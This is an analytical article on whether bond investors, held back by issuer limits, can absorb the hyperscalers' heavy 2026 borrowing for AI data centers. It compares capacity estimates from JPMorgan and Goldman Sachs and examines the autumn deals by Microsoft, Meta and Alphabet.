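John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, has seen bonds from AA and A companies trade at BBB or even BB levels, and still expects better prices for buyers. Queen argues that companies hoping to earn 30% to 50% on AI may not care about paying another 50 or 100 basis points and will keep borrowing, so the bonds "are going to be a better deal down the road".

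A premium of 55 basis points is wiped out if the spread on a bond with a duration of 14 widens by another four basis points within the year. A fund manager who believes Alphabet will repay in full may still expect to lose money by lending to it now, and so has reason to wait. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management told Reuters that many investors were keeping money aside to buy hyperscaler debt later, at wider spreads.

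## Could the market run out of buyers at any reasonable price?

Wider spreads will attract investors who are holding back cash for them, but not those who have already lent Alphabet as much as their rules allow. Reschke's confidence that banks will find a price is justified only if enough buyers are still below their limits.

Investors normally want more of a bond as its price falls, so the demand curve slopes downward. Some funds like the company less and need a higher yield to buy at all. Even a fund that likes the company wants more compensation as its holding grows, because it would lose more in a default. The steeper the curve, the more extra yield the company must offer to sell another $10 billion of bonds, perhaps 50 basis points instead of a few.

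An issuer limit caps how much of a company's debt an investor can buy, however high the spread. Suppose an insurer has a $10 billion bond portfolio and may lend at most 2.5% of it, or $250 million, to any one company. It already owns $180 million of a hyperscaler's bonds. It would like to buy another $50 million at a spread of 120 basis points, or another $90 million at 140, but its limit leaves room for only $70 million. Once the insurer has bought that much, the banks can't sell it more by raising the spread.

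Suppose the insurer also owns $60 million of bonds from a separate company whose data center the hyperscaler rents. If the insurer's risk managers count those bonds as lending to the hyperscaler, its holding rises to $240 million, leaving room for only $10 million more. The insurer buys that $10 million at 120 basis points and would buy no more at 140.

Across a whole market, borrowing gets expensive well before the last buyer is full. Imagine a $25 billion sale for which investors would take $20 billion at 120 basis points, plus $0.25 billion for each extra basis point. It sells at 140:

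20 + 0.25 × (140 − 120) = 25

If the investors behind half of that demand reach their limits, the rest will take $10 billion at 120 and $0.125 billion for each extra basis point. The same sale then needs a spread of 240:

10 + 0.125 × (240 − 120) = 25

The extra 100 basis points would cost the company $250 million a year. The bonds could still be sold at that spread, but many companies would refuse to pay it. And if the remaining investors have room for only $22 billion in total, the company can't sell the whole $25 billion deal at any spread.

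### Which investors respond to a better price?

Insurers are among the largest buyers of long company bonds, and they respond little to price. In *Institutional Corporate Bond Pricing* (2026), Bretscher, Schmid and colleagues estimated investors' demand from detailed records of who holds which bonds. Insurers concentrated on investment-grade debt and changed their holdings little as yields moved, while mutual funds adjusted theirs much more readily, including by shifting between rating groups. A 2022 version of the paper also reported that different types of investors prefer starkly different maturities.

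Insurers are unlikely to sell a hyperscaler's bonds just because another investment offers a slightly higher spread. But a hyperscaler that suddenly wants to sell several times its usual amount of bonds can't expect a few extra basis points to attract much more money from insurers. Most of the extra demand has to come from funds, which are also quicker to sell.

In *Corporate Bond Multipliers*, Chaudhary, Fu and Li (2026) studied how far bond prices move when demand shifts. The effect was very small for a single bond, because investors can easily switch to a close substitute, but it was much larger for groups of similar bonds and grew as the groups got broader. A fund can replace a 30-year Amazon bond with a 30-year Alphabet bond, but when both companies are borrowing heavily, that switch doesn't reduce the total amount of debt investors have to hold.

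That result fits what happened in July, when Amazon's sale widened spreads on other hyperscalers' bonds the same day. It also suggests that testing the price one deal at a time can mislead. A bank may correctly find that Alphabet could borrow another $5 billion at almost no extra interest, and the same may be true of Amazon and Meta. But if all three borrowed that much together, they would each pay noticeably more.

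Investors' capacity can grow. Kubitza, an economist at the European Central Bank, found in a 2023 paper that insurers used incoming premiums to buy more of the kinds of bonds they already favored. This raised bond prices and lowered companies' borrowing costs, and the companies responded by issuing more. If the invented insurer's portfolio grows by 5%, its limit on each company rises by $12.5 million, which helps if a company's debt grows at a similar pace but does very little if it doubles.

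Losses on earlier purchases can make the curve steeper. Fang, a finance researcher at Drexel University, found that when mutual funds have to sell, yields move more on groups of bonds where insurers have large unrealized losses. This is likely because selling at a loss uses up an insurer's regulatory capital, so it can't easily raise cash to buy bargains. Most of the hyperscaler bonds sold since early 2025 had wider spreads by July than at issue, and Treasury yields had risen too, so many insurers probably have large unrealized losses now.

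### How much is $1.7 trillion of room?

*Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* reports that JPMorgan's strategists thought hyperscalers could sell another $1.7 trillion of bonds before concentration became a bigger worry, because insurers still had room to add hyperscaler debt and the high-grade market was far less concentrated than in previous credit cycles. The account omits the strategists' calculation, including the time period and the level of concentration they used as the limit.

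Goldman Sachs's two estimates, given by its head of credit strategy research, Amanda Lynam, in a podcast transcript (Goldman Sachs, 2026), are easier to follow. The first is of how much the companies could owe and still have investment-grade balance sheets. She allows debt to rise to three times a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or to two times after subtracting cash from the debt, which leaves room for around $2 trillion more borrowing.

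Lynam then estimates that the US market could hold another $510 billion of hyperscaler debt. Her benchmark is the three largest issuers in the US investment-grade index, all banks. None has more than $175 billion of debt in the index or makes up more than 2.3% of it. If each of five hyperscalers borrowed that much, they would owe $875 billion, so her estimate implies that they owe $365 billion now. The two bank figures imply an index of about $7.6 trillion, and $365 billion is 4.8% of that, the same share that Slok reported.

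Adding JPMorgan's estimate of $1.7 trillion to $365 billion gives about $2.07 trillion, or an average of $413 billion for each of the five hyperscalers. If the rest of the market stayed the same size, the five together would make up 22% of the market. The average hyperscaler would make up 4.4%, almost twice the share of the largest bank today.

The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates. The third comes from Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who counts six hyperscalers that together make up about 5% of the index. 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元 小摩：债市有能力消化发债潮、科技巨头仍可加杠杆* (2026) reports that she based the estimate on the companies' low debt compared with other investment-grade borrowers.

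| Estimate | Basis | Extra debt | Average company's share of the market afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | debt compared with earnings | about $2 trillion | 4.9% |
| JPMorgan's strategists | concentration, method unpublished | $1.7 trillion | 4.4% |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management | debt compared with other borrowers | $1.5 trillion | 3.4% |
| Goldman Sachs | size of the largest banks | $510 billion | 2.2% |

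These shares assume that the companies sell all the extra debt in dollars and that other borrowing stays constant. The shares would be lower if the companies sold some of the debt in other currencies or if other borrowing grew, but the gap between the estimates would remain. The strategists described their $1.7 trillion as a limit on concentration, but it is close to the two estimates based on what the companies could afford to owe and more than three times the estimate based on how large any borrower has become in today's market. They may have used a peak from an earlier credit cycle as their benchmark, which would fit their remark about concentration, but this is a guess.

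Lynam considered the market's capacity the tighter constraint, and her clients told her that even the comparison with banks might be too optimistic. Many of them already own a lot of technology shares and would lose on both the shares and the bonds if AI disappointed. Hyperscalers also sell longer bonds than banks do, so each dollar of debt carries more risk. She still saw meaningful room for more borrowing through 2026 and well into 2027, after which she expected other markets to make up the shortfall.

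Whether $510 billion is enough depends on how long the companies need to borrow. Brill (2026), who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, expects in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow will hit a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. If 2027 is the worst year, the shortfalls for 2026 to 2028 can't add up to more than $600 billion. JPMorgan's $1.7 trillion would cover that easily. Goldman's $510 billion might also be enough, since about 31% of the bond money in Brill's totals for 2026 came from sales in other currencies. But dividends, acquisitions and maturing debt would use up the margin.

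Debt sold by other companies could use up the room investors have for hyperscaler debt. Fortune (2026) reports a JPMorgan forecast that high-grade corporate debt will supply more than $2.1 trillion of data-center financing over five years. That is consistent with the bank's $1.7 trillion of room because utilities, developers and separate project companies will sell part of the debt. But if investors count much of that part against the hyperscalers renting the data centers, $1.7 trillion is no longer a comfortable margin.

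### Investors with limits of their own

Capital Group's Karen Choi told Reuters, in a report carried by CTV News, that many pension and insurance investors cap their lending to one company at roughly 2% to 3% of assets. If every investor in the $7.6 trillion market applied such a cap to its holdings there, one company could owe at most $152 billion to $228 billion. Five companies could then add $395 billion to $775 billion to what they owe now. That range is in line with Goldman's comparison and far below JPMorgan's estimate.

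The real ceiling is probably higher. An insurer may apply its 2% to everything it owns, including Treasuries and mortgages, which allows more company debt than the calculation does. Funds that track the main investment-grade index don't need a limit, because they buy each company in proportion to its debt. (Some high-yield indices cap each issuer at 2% or 3%, Lynam notes, but the investment-grade ones don't.) But many investors will choose to stay well below their caps, so total orders will fall short of what the caps allow.

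JPMorgan's strategists said in July that insurers hadn't reached their limits. By September, some institutions were getting close to theirs once they counted debt from related data-center companies, according to Wellington's Loren Moran in KSL. Both can be true because the statements come from different months and Moran wasn't talking only about insurers. The strategists may also have counted only bonds that the hyperscalers sold in their own names. In the invented portfolio, including the related companies' debt was enough to reduce the remaining room from $70 million to $10 million.

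Order books show insurers' behavior more directly. Zach Ablon, who runs a credit sales desk at Goldman Sachs, said that in the first quarter of 2026 about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year bonds in a large AI deal. By the end of the second quarter, about half as many did. He listed weak performance, concentration limits and rising capital spending as possible reasons.

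An insurer that has stopped ordering bonds may have no room for more, or it may just dislike the price. Alphabet's August sale suggests that price was the bigger problem, at least for Alphabet. Orders reached $115 billion after its spreads had widened, which couldn't have happened if most large buyers had been out of room. But nobody outside the deal knows how many of those orders came from insurers or were for the longest bonds, where demand is weakest.

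Hyperscalers account for a large share of new long bonds. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026) puts the companies at around 4% of outstanding investment-grade debt but a third of new bonds with maturities of 30 years or more. Ablon's broader group of AI borrowers sold 40% of this year's bonds of 15 years or longer. When debt is weighted by duration, Amazon is now the largest issuer in the index, up from 20th last year, and Alphabet has risen from 86th to 18th.

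Before the AI boom, Ablon's clients often waited for 30-year bonds because companies sold so few. That shortage is over. J.P. Morgan Asset Management describes US demand for long company debt as narrow compared with demand in Europe, where pension funds need long bonds to match what they owe retirees. A hyperscaler can avoid a shortage of 30-year buyers by selling five-year bonds, but it then has to refinance a data center several times over its life, at whatever spread investors demand each time.

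If existing holders started selling, someone would have to buy those bonds as well as the new ones. US insurers added $18 billion of investment-grade debt in 2026 and asset managers $12 billion, according to BNY's data, but BNY warns that paper losses could make them reluctant to buy during a selloff. Securities dealers were "net short", meaning they had sold more company bonds than they owned. They could buy some bonds at first, though not necessarily the ones investors wanted to sell.

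The US Federal Reserve calmed the market in 2020 by promising to buy company debt, and bought only $14 billion of it. BNY thinks the present Fed would set an extremely high bar for doing that again. BNY saw no immediate cause for alarm, and dealers' quotes for buying and selling were still close together. Even so, investors who are absorbing new supply now could become much less willing to buy it after a shock.

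### Debt sold through someone else

The hyperscalers' bond totals leave out debt that other companies raise to build data centers for them. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes the usual structure. Investors set up a separate company, often called a special-purpose vehicle, to buy or build the data center. They put in some of the money as shareholders, and the vehicle borrows the rest, usually through a private placement, which means selling the debt to selected institutions instead of the public.

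The hyperscaler typically owns a minority stake and signs a long lease or agrees to buy the center's computing capacity. It may also guarantee part of the arrangement. The vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders. The hyperscaler avoids paying for the building up front and keeps most of the debt off its balance sheet, but it has promised years of payments. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing".

Investors have good reason to count such a bond toward their limit on the tenant. A data center has few other uses, so if Meta stopped paying rent, the owner would need to find another customer for a huge computing site, perhaps when other sites were also empty. How much of the bond to count is less clear, because it depends on what Meta has promised. A full guarantee makes the bond close to Meta's own debt, while a lease that Meta can leave early makes lenders depend more on the value of the building.

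After weak early demand, the $12.5 billion bond for Meta's data center in Texas priced at initial talk, the level first suggested to investors. Advisor Perspectives calls that rare for a high-grade deal. Meta had already raised $25 billion in its own name in April, so an investor who bought both deals in proportion to their size, and counted both as exposure to Meta, would have 50% more exposure than from the April bonds alone.

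The banks evidently didn't think they could cut the spread without losing orders they needed. Some buyers may have reached their limits on Meta debt. The banks might also have started with a tighter spread than usual, or investors might have disliked lending to a project instead of to Meta itself. The bond did sell at the first spread proposed, so it isn't an example of a bond that couldn't sell at any price. Raising the spread during the sale would have been a better test, because a lack of new orders would have suggested that buyers had reached their limits.

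Investors can also ask for better terms instead of a higher yield. Brill reports that they increasingly want data-center debt to be repaid faster and prefer finished projects to ones under construction. They also want stronger lease protections and more collateral. Such terms can bring back buyers whom another 20 basis points of yield wouldn't persuade, but a fund that has reached its limit on exposure to the tenant still can't buy.

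JPMorgan's strategists expect many more of these deals. Six investment-grade data-center financings had already been completed by August, and the strategists had identified seven more, including four they expected from Oracle's data centers for OpenAI, according to 金融界. Goldman Sachs forecasts about $300 billion of project and data-center deals in 2027, in addition to what the hyperscalers borrow directly. That would make the vehicles' debt comparable to the hyperscalers' own bond sales in 2026.

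Prices give a mixed picture of demand for this debt. JPMorgan's strategists found that securitized data-center debt had held up better than AI companies' bonds, but Ablon thought about 17 of 23 joint-venture data-center deals were trading at higher yields than when they were sold. Some of that increase may be due to rising Treasury yields, which pushed up yields on almost everything. The securitized deals tend to involve finished buildings with tenants paying rent, so they may have held up because they carry less risk.

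The main bond indices exclude much of this market. Many vehicles sell "144A-for-life" bonds, which only large institutions can buy and which the borrower never registers for public sale. J.P. Morgan Asset Management points out that the Bloomberg US Corporate index excludes these bonds. The hyperscalers' 4.8% share of the index therefore understates what some investors have lent against the hyperscalers' promises. The borrower also loses some potential buyers, because funds that track the index don't need to own the bonds.

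More of this debt is likely to reach the investment-grade market later, because developers often pay for construction with bank loans or high-yield bonds, then refinance once the data center opens and rent comes in. So two or three years after a project is announced, it can use up the room investors have for exposure to a hyperscaler, even if the hyperscaler itself sells no bonds.

### Who counted $1.65 trillion of hidden debt?

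The estimate that the companies' hidden borrowing totals $1.65 trillion comes from Kohei Yamada's article in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026), published on 21 July. Ma (2026), in *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury*, attributes it only to "one tally", though Ma had credited Nikkei a month earlier.

Yamada counted commitments that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had disclosed in the notes to their accounts but not yet recorded on their balance sheets. These are mainly leases on data centers that haven't opened and long-term orders for undelivered chips and servers. The total had grown eightfold in four years. Meta had about $420 billion and Oracle $273.3 billion. Some of Yamada's data are estimates.

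The $1.65 trillion is mostly future commitments rather than debt in the ordinary sense. In *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, a post on a financial-software company's blog, Leung (2026) rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and found $821.4 billion of leases that hadn't started and $829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments. The five companies' borrowings were about $430 billion. Yamada had compared the hidden total with $1.35 trillion of debt on the balance sheets, but Leung found that the $1.35 trillion was the companies' total liabilities, which include unpaid taxes and money owed to suppliers.

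The tally also adds up payments due over as many as 30 years as if they were all due today. A lease costing $100 million a year for 15 years adds $1.5 billion to the tally. At an interest rate of 6%, those payments are worth about $971 million now, which is closer to the amount the company would record as a liability when the lease began.

The commitments are still real, and the rating agency Moody's calls them "debt-equivalent". It counted $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centers under construction, almost exactly Leung's total for leases. Leung's count rose to $2.14 trillion after Alphabet published its next accounts. In late August, Morgan Stanley put unstarted leases at $1.1 trillion for the five hyperscalers. It also counted $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments, but that includes the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, as Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger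 than you think* (2026) reports.

None of this can simply be subtracted from JPMorgan's $1.7 trillion of room. An order for chips takes up no space in a bond fund, but the hyperscaler eventually has to pay for them and may sell bonds to do so. A lease takes up space only when a developer borrows against it. Morgan Stanley's analysts explain that developers and suppliers can borrow this way before the hyperscaler has paid anything or recorded a liability. Counting both the lease and the developer's bond would count the same data center twice, because the rent repays the bond.

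### Do other currencies bring in new buyers?

When American investors get close to their limits, a company can look for lenders elsewhere. In February, Alphabet raised almost $32 billion in less than 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). Its dollar sale raised $20 billion, and the rest came from sterling and Swiss franc sales, each the largest corporate bond sale ever in its market.

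The sterling sale included £1 billion of 100-year bonds, the first from a major technology company since Motorola's in 1997. Orders were nearly ten times the amount on offer, and pension funds and insurers were the main buyers, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. The spread was about 120 basis points over ten-year British government bonds. The maturities are too different to compare that with the spreads on Alphabet's 40-year dollar bonds.

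Most of these buyers were probably new. A British pension fund that owes pensions in pounds for decades has a use for a very long sterling bond, but much less use for a 40-year dollar bond. But the £10 billion of orders for the £1 billion bond was small next to the $115 billion for Alphabet's August sale, and a few large funds could have placed most of it. Those orders don't show that the buyers would take £10 billion of such bonds, or another £1 billion every year.

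In May, Alphabet sold bonds worth €9 billion, C$8.5 billion and ¥576.5 billion, and in August it sold A$5.5 billion in Australia. According to Cleary Gottlieb, A$3.5 billion of the Australian bonds comes due within five years and only A$1 billion, or 18%, runs for more than ten. In Alphabet's US dollar sale three weeks earlier, 40% ran for more than ten years. Australian buyers therefore supplied useful money but took little of the long-term debt that US investors were finding hardest to absorb.

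Global asset managers buy bonds in many currencies, and a manager's limit on Alphabet debt normally covers all of them because the same company has to repay. A manager that buys A$50 million of Alphabet bonds has that much less room for the next US dollar sale. The Australian dollar sale adds new demand only to the extent that local pension funds, insurers and banks buy the bonds.

Prices suggest that the pools of dollar and euro investors overlap only partly. PIMCO found that Amazon's and Alphabet's dollar bonds had done worse than their euro bonds. If the same investors dominated both markets, they could have sold the expensive euro bonds and bought the cheap dollar ones, closing most of the gap beyond the cost of hedging currency risk. But hyperscaler bonds had also been among the worst performers in every market where the companies issued them, so heavy supply seems to hurt their performance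 abroad too.

Evidence on foreign purchases of US debt is mixed. BNY found that foreign investors' holdings of US investment-grade bonds had fallen by just over $1 billion in 2026, despite record issuance. Yardeni cited official data showing that private foreign investors had bought more US corporate bonds than Treasuries over the past year. Both could be right, because BNY's data presumably cover only its own clients and the periods differ. If BNY's clients are typical, some foreign investors may be buying hyperscaler bonds in their own currencies instead of in dollars. Alphabet would then have fewer new lenders than its list of currencies suggests.

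Smaller markets can also fill up quickly. In many of them, a single deal made a hyperscaler the largest non-financial borrower, so local funds may have little room for a second deal. Lynam thought Europe was large enough to supply more AI debt than it had. She also pointed to $4.5 trillion that private credit, infrastructure, property and private equity funds had yet to invest worldwide. But those funds have other uses for the money, and some of it comes from insurers that already own the hyperscalers' bonds.

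## Did the deals after August bear JPMorgan out?

No hyperscaler sold investment-grade dollar bonds for two months after Reschke's interview. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, counts $182 billion of dollar bonds sold by the five hyperscalers in 2026 by the end of October. That is exactly the sum of Alphabet's $45 billion, Amazon's $62 billion, and $25 billion each from Meta, Oracle and Microsoft. Only Microsoft's sale, on 29 October, came after early August.

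Other companies found borrowing easier. In September the insurance broker Aon drew $65 billion of orders for a $13.5 billion bond deal to pay for an acquisition, and its banks cut the spread on the 30-year bonds by 35 basis points. Reuters reported, in an article KSL published on 22 September, that buyers chased bonds like Aon's but demanded concessions from AI borrowers.

The split is hard to see in the order books. Aon's cover ratio was 4.8, barely above Alphabet's 4.6 in August. But Alphabet had paid a concession of 10 to 15 basis points, while Wellington's Loren Moran said recent insurance and pharmaceutical deals had needed little or none. Size may explain some of that difference, since Alphabet sold nearly twice as many bonds as Aon.

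Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at Brown Advisory, told Reuters that his firm was being very selective about hyperscaler debt because more supply was coming and returns on AI spending were hard to foresee. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors said that several hyperscaler deals had traded poorly after pricing. By early October, the extra yield on hyperscaler bonds had risen about 25 basis points since the start of the year, compared with 4 for the investment-grade market overall, according to figures from The Information cited in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

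The hyperscalers then returned all at once. Aon is in the table for comparison:

| Sale | Size | Highest reported orders | Cover ratio | First spread on longest tranche | Final spread on longest tranche |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aon, September | $13.5 billion | $65 billion | 4.8 | | |
| Microsoft, 29 October | $25 billion | $115 billion | 4.6 | 135 (40 years) | 105 |
| Alphabet, 2 November | €6 billion | €17.1 billion | 2.9 | | |
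| Meta, 3 November | $15 billion | $58 billion | 3.9 | 250 (30 years) | 220 |
| Meta, 4 November | €9 billion | €53 billion | 5.9 | about 370 (38 years) | 333 |

Spreads are in basis points. Spreads on the euro bonds are measured over mid-swaps, a standard euro benchmark rate, so they aren't comparable with the dollar spreads.

### What Microsoft's old bond predicted

Microsoft had the best chance of borrowing cheaply. Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only US public companies with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P. Microsoft had also gone more than nine years without a US investment-grade bond sale, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). Few funds can therefore have been near their limits on how much of its debt they may hold.

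JPMorgan was one of the three banks running Microsoft's bond sale, according to 张, in *微软时隔逾九年重返美国高评级债市，拟筹资至少250亿美元，盘前涨幅收窄至1.3%*. The banks first proposed a spread of 135 basis points on the 40-year bond. That was about the level of similar bonds from lower-rated Alphabet and Amazon, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Orders reached $115 billion and the final spread was 105 basis points, according to Söderlund (2026), in *Storslam för Microsoft*.

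Microsoft's deal was the same size as Alphabet's in August and drew the same reported peak orders, but Microsoft paid 25 basis points less to borrow for 40 years. Brett Kozlowski of GW&K wasn't surprised, because investors can rarely buy long AAA bonds that yield more than 6%.

The sale is also a fairly good test of whether anyone could have known the price beforehand. One of Microsoft's 2017 bonds matures in 2057, a year after its new 30-year bond. Atkins reports that the old bond traded that week at a spread of 74 basis points, about 15 more than at the start of October. The new bond priced at 95, so Microsoft seems to have paid a concession of about 21 basis points.

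An investor who added the 10 to 22 basis points that Alphabet and Amazon had paid over the summer to the old bond's spread of 74 would have predicted a spread of 84 to 96 for the new one. The actual spread was near the top of that range. This comparison may slightly overstate Microsoft's concession. The old bond has a coupon of only 4.5%, so it trades at about 78 cents on the dollar, and that discount may have attracted some investors and narrowed its spread.

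The timing of Microsoft's bond sale was harder to foresee. Less than a day earlier, Goldman Sachs's credit strategists had judged that the company wouldn't need to borrow, at least that quarter, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026).

On the morning after the sale, Microsoft's new 5-, 10- and 30-year bonds traded at spreads 2 to 3 basis points wider, after poorly received results from Amazon and Intel. That would lower the 30-year bond's price by at most about 0.4%. By comparison, SpaceX's 30-year bonds had lost up to 3.6% in two days in June.

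### Meta's steady cover ratio and much higher price

Five days after Microsoft's sale, Meta sold 30-year bonds at a spread of 220 basis points, more than twice Microsoft's 95. The difference was smaller on shorter debt. Meta's bonds due in 2031 have a coupon of 5.85%, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026), while Microsoft's five-year coupon is 5.20%.

When Meta sold $25 billion of bonds in April, investors placed up to $96 billion of orders, 3.8 times the amount on offer. In November they placed up to $58 billion of orders for $15 billion of bonds, a ratio of 3.9. Yet the November spread was nearly 90 basis points higher than April's, even after the banks had cut it by 30, according to 观点网's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). If the April bond ran for more than 30 years, as hyperscalers' longest bonds often do, the rise for bonds of the same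 maturity was even larger.

Each $1 billion of 30-year debt now costs Meta about $9 million a year more than it would have at April's spread. Investors who bought comparable bonds in April have also done badly. Those bonds have a duration of about 12, so a 90-basis-point rise in the spread cuts their price by nearly 11%, before counting any loss from higher Treasury yields.

The ratio held steady because orders and the size of the bond sale both fell by 40%. A wider spread should ordinarily attract more orders, but Meta received $38 billion less in orders at a much wider spread, so demand for its debt had dropped sharply.

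For a rough idea of how far, take the finding by Hotchkiss and colleagues that orders shrink by about 0.8% for each basis point of tightening. If the banks had started 90 basis points lower, closer to April's price, the peak would have been about

58 × 0.992⁹⁰ ≈ $28 billion

That is 1.9 times the $15 billion Meta sold, but it would barely have covered a deal of April's size, even before any investors dropped out. The estimate is based on much smaller price cuts, and applying it to one this large probably overstates demand, since few investors would buy a new Meta bond at 130 if the old ones already paid about 200.

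As with Alphabet in August, the size of the order book depended heavily on the starting price the banks set. A ratio of 3.9 supports Reschke's confidence that the bonds would sell, but it is almost no guide to the cost.

A general fall in corporate bond prices explains little of the 90-basis-point increase. The spread on the US investment-grade market was about 89 basis points in early November, slightly below its March high of 93. Most of the increase must be specific to Meta or to AI borrowers, and Microsoft's bond sale five days earlier suggests that much of it was specific to Meta.

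Meta's finances had weakened. S&P put a negative outlook on its rating on 30 October, and its free cash flow had fallen to minus $2.12 billion. Five-year insurance against a Meta default cost 116 basis points a year by late October, according to InternetUA, up from about 76 in July.

JPMorgan's strategists blamed supply for the wider hyperscaler spreads in July, but that explanation fits Meta less well in November. Until then Meta had sold $25 billion of its own bonds in 2026, while Alphabet had raised $80.8 billion in all currencies by the end of September, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). Supply could still be part of the explanation if investors were counting the debt of Meta's data-center partners, or the bonds they expected Meta to sell later.

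Meta had also expanded plans for a share sale that could reach $97.5 billion. Selling shares should reassure bondholders because the cash reduces Meta's need to borrow, but investors can also infer from the size of the plan how much money Meta thinks it needs. These effects are hard to separate, and the bonds priced badly despite the planned sale.

Surprise may have added to the cost. Rijo (2026) points out in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* that about two weeks before the sale, Meta's finance chief had told analysts the company had no specific financing plans to announce. Elfner had warned in September that surprise sales can make later deals more expensive. Still, JPMorgan's strategists had predicted in August that Meta would hold a sale in the autumn, so it can't have surprised everyone.

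### Record orders in euros

Reschke had expected more AI debt to move to Europe, and in the first week of November it did. Alphabet sold €6 billion of bonds on 2 November, its second euro deal of the year, and paid a wider spread on every tranche than in May. In August PIMCO had found that Alphabet's euro bonds were holding up better than its dollar ones. But by November, spreads on Alphabet's existing euro bonds had widened by as much as 60 basis points since the bonds began trading, according to 东方财富网's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026).

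Investors placed more than €17 billion of orders, according to the banks' memo on the sale (Kitson, 2026, *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*). Most of the demand was for the longest tranche, the 19-year bonds, whereas long bonds had been the hardest to place in the US. European pension funds' need for long debt probably explains the difference, though 19 years is well short of the 40 that Alphabet asked of dollar investors.

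Meta followed two days later with its first euro bonds, which drew €53 billion of orders, a European record for a company. The brewer AB InBev had set the previous record of €31 billion in 2016. In *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, Ehsan (2026) finds that Meta's spreads in the two November deals were 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's at similar maturities. Meta paid 263 basis points over the benchmark on bonds due in 2044, while Alphabet paid 185 on bonds due in 2045.

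Investors ordered nearly six times as many bonds as Meta was selling but less than three times as many as Alphabet was selling, even though they treated Alphabet as much the safer borrower. Meta's higher yield presumably attracted some of those orders. The sale also gave funds their first chance to buy Meta's bonds in euros instead of only in dollars, an advantage Meta's later euro sales won't have.

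Meta's yields were only 0.27 to 0.77 percentage points above Alphabet's, or 1.07 to 1.14 times as high, because both companies' yields include the same benchmark rate. On Meta's €1.75 billion of 2044 bonds, the extra 78 basis points costs the company about €13.7 million a year.

The ratio between the two companies' spreads stays fairly constant across maturities, so the gap in basis points grows because every borrower pays a wider spread on longer debt. Ehsan suggests that the gap grows because lenders charge most for the years when AI returns are hardest to forecast. That may be true, but the widening gap is weak evidence for it.

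Meta had planned to raise $20 billion across the two currencies, according to 观点网. The $15 billion dollar sale left about $5 billion to raise in Europe, but Meta sold roughly twice that amount there. Its banks still tightened the spreads by about 37 basis points on both the shortest and the longest tranche. A company running out of lenders could hardly have sold so much more than planned at tighter spreads, so the euro sale is the best evidence of the autumn that AI bonds will sell when they pay investors enough.

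### Sixty-seven billion dollars in a week

Goldman Sachs's strategists counted three hyperscaler deals, together worth $41.7 billion, between 29 October and their report on 3 November. Two more deals, together worth $25 billion, followed within days. They brought the total since 29 October to about $67 billion and the total for 2026 to $296 billion. In July, Goldman had forecast about $250 billion for the whole year.

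华尔街见闻 names Amazon among the borrowers in its account of the report, but this seems to be a mistake. Microsoft's $25 billion and Alphabet's €6 billion ($6.7 billion) leave $10 billion of the first total for Oracle. Meta's two sales match the other $25 billion almost exactly.

The deals also add up to within 2% of Goldman's yearly total. BNP Paribas had counted $220 billion by 10 August, Alphabet's Australian bonds added about $4 billion later that month, and the November deals bring the sum to $291 billion.

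Goldman says the rush happened because the five companies' combined free cash flow had turned negative in the third quarter and some of them were borrowing early for 2027 in case the market closed. Meta wrote in a regulatory filing that timing was critical and that it needed to secure capital before competitors used up the available sources.

Goldman doesn't expect bond sales by hyperscalers to ease much in 2027. It raised its forecast for that year from $420 billion in September to $440 billion in November. If companies were only borrowing early, they should have less to sell in 2027, and their rush would partly explain why they paid so much to borrow in November.

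Borrowing in haste was certainly expensive. Goldman found that AI borrowers' concessions averaged about 18 basis points in November, compared with less than 7 for other companies and about 8 for AI deals since the start of 2025. On a $25 billion sale, a concession of 18 basis points instead of 7 adds $27.5 million a year in interest.

The November average covers only the first few days of the month, so it reflects only a handful of deals. AI deals are also larger. Of the 27 dollar deals of $10 billion or more in 2026, the 14 AI-related ones averaged about $24 billion and the other 13 about $13 billion. Since a borrower has to attract less eager buyers to sell a bigger deal, some of the 11-basis-point gap would exist even if nobody had doubts about AI.

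Conditions were getting worse for other borrowers too. The investment-grade spread was 78 basis points in late September and about 89 on 4 November, although the two figures may come from different indices. Goldman's concession figure of nearly 7 basis points for companies outside AI also looks high compared with BNY's average of 2.95 for the first half of the year.

### Did repeated testing find a price?

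Reschke's view implied that nobody knows the price of an AI bond until the banks test it. If AI bonds were especially hard to price, the banks should have had to move further from the spread they first proposed than they do on other deals. They cut the spread by up to 30 basis points for Microsoft, 30 for Meta's dollar bonds and about 37 for its euro bonds. The average cut for investment-grade dollar bonds is 25, and banks cut 35 on 30-year bonds from Aon, an insurance broker. By this measure, the price of the AI deals was hardly more uncertain than that of Aon's.

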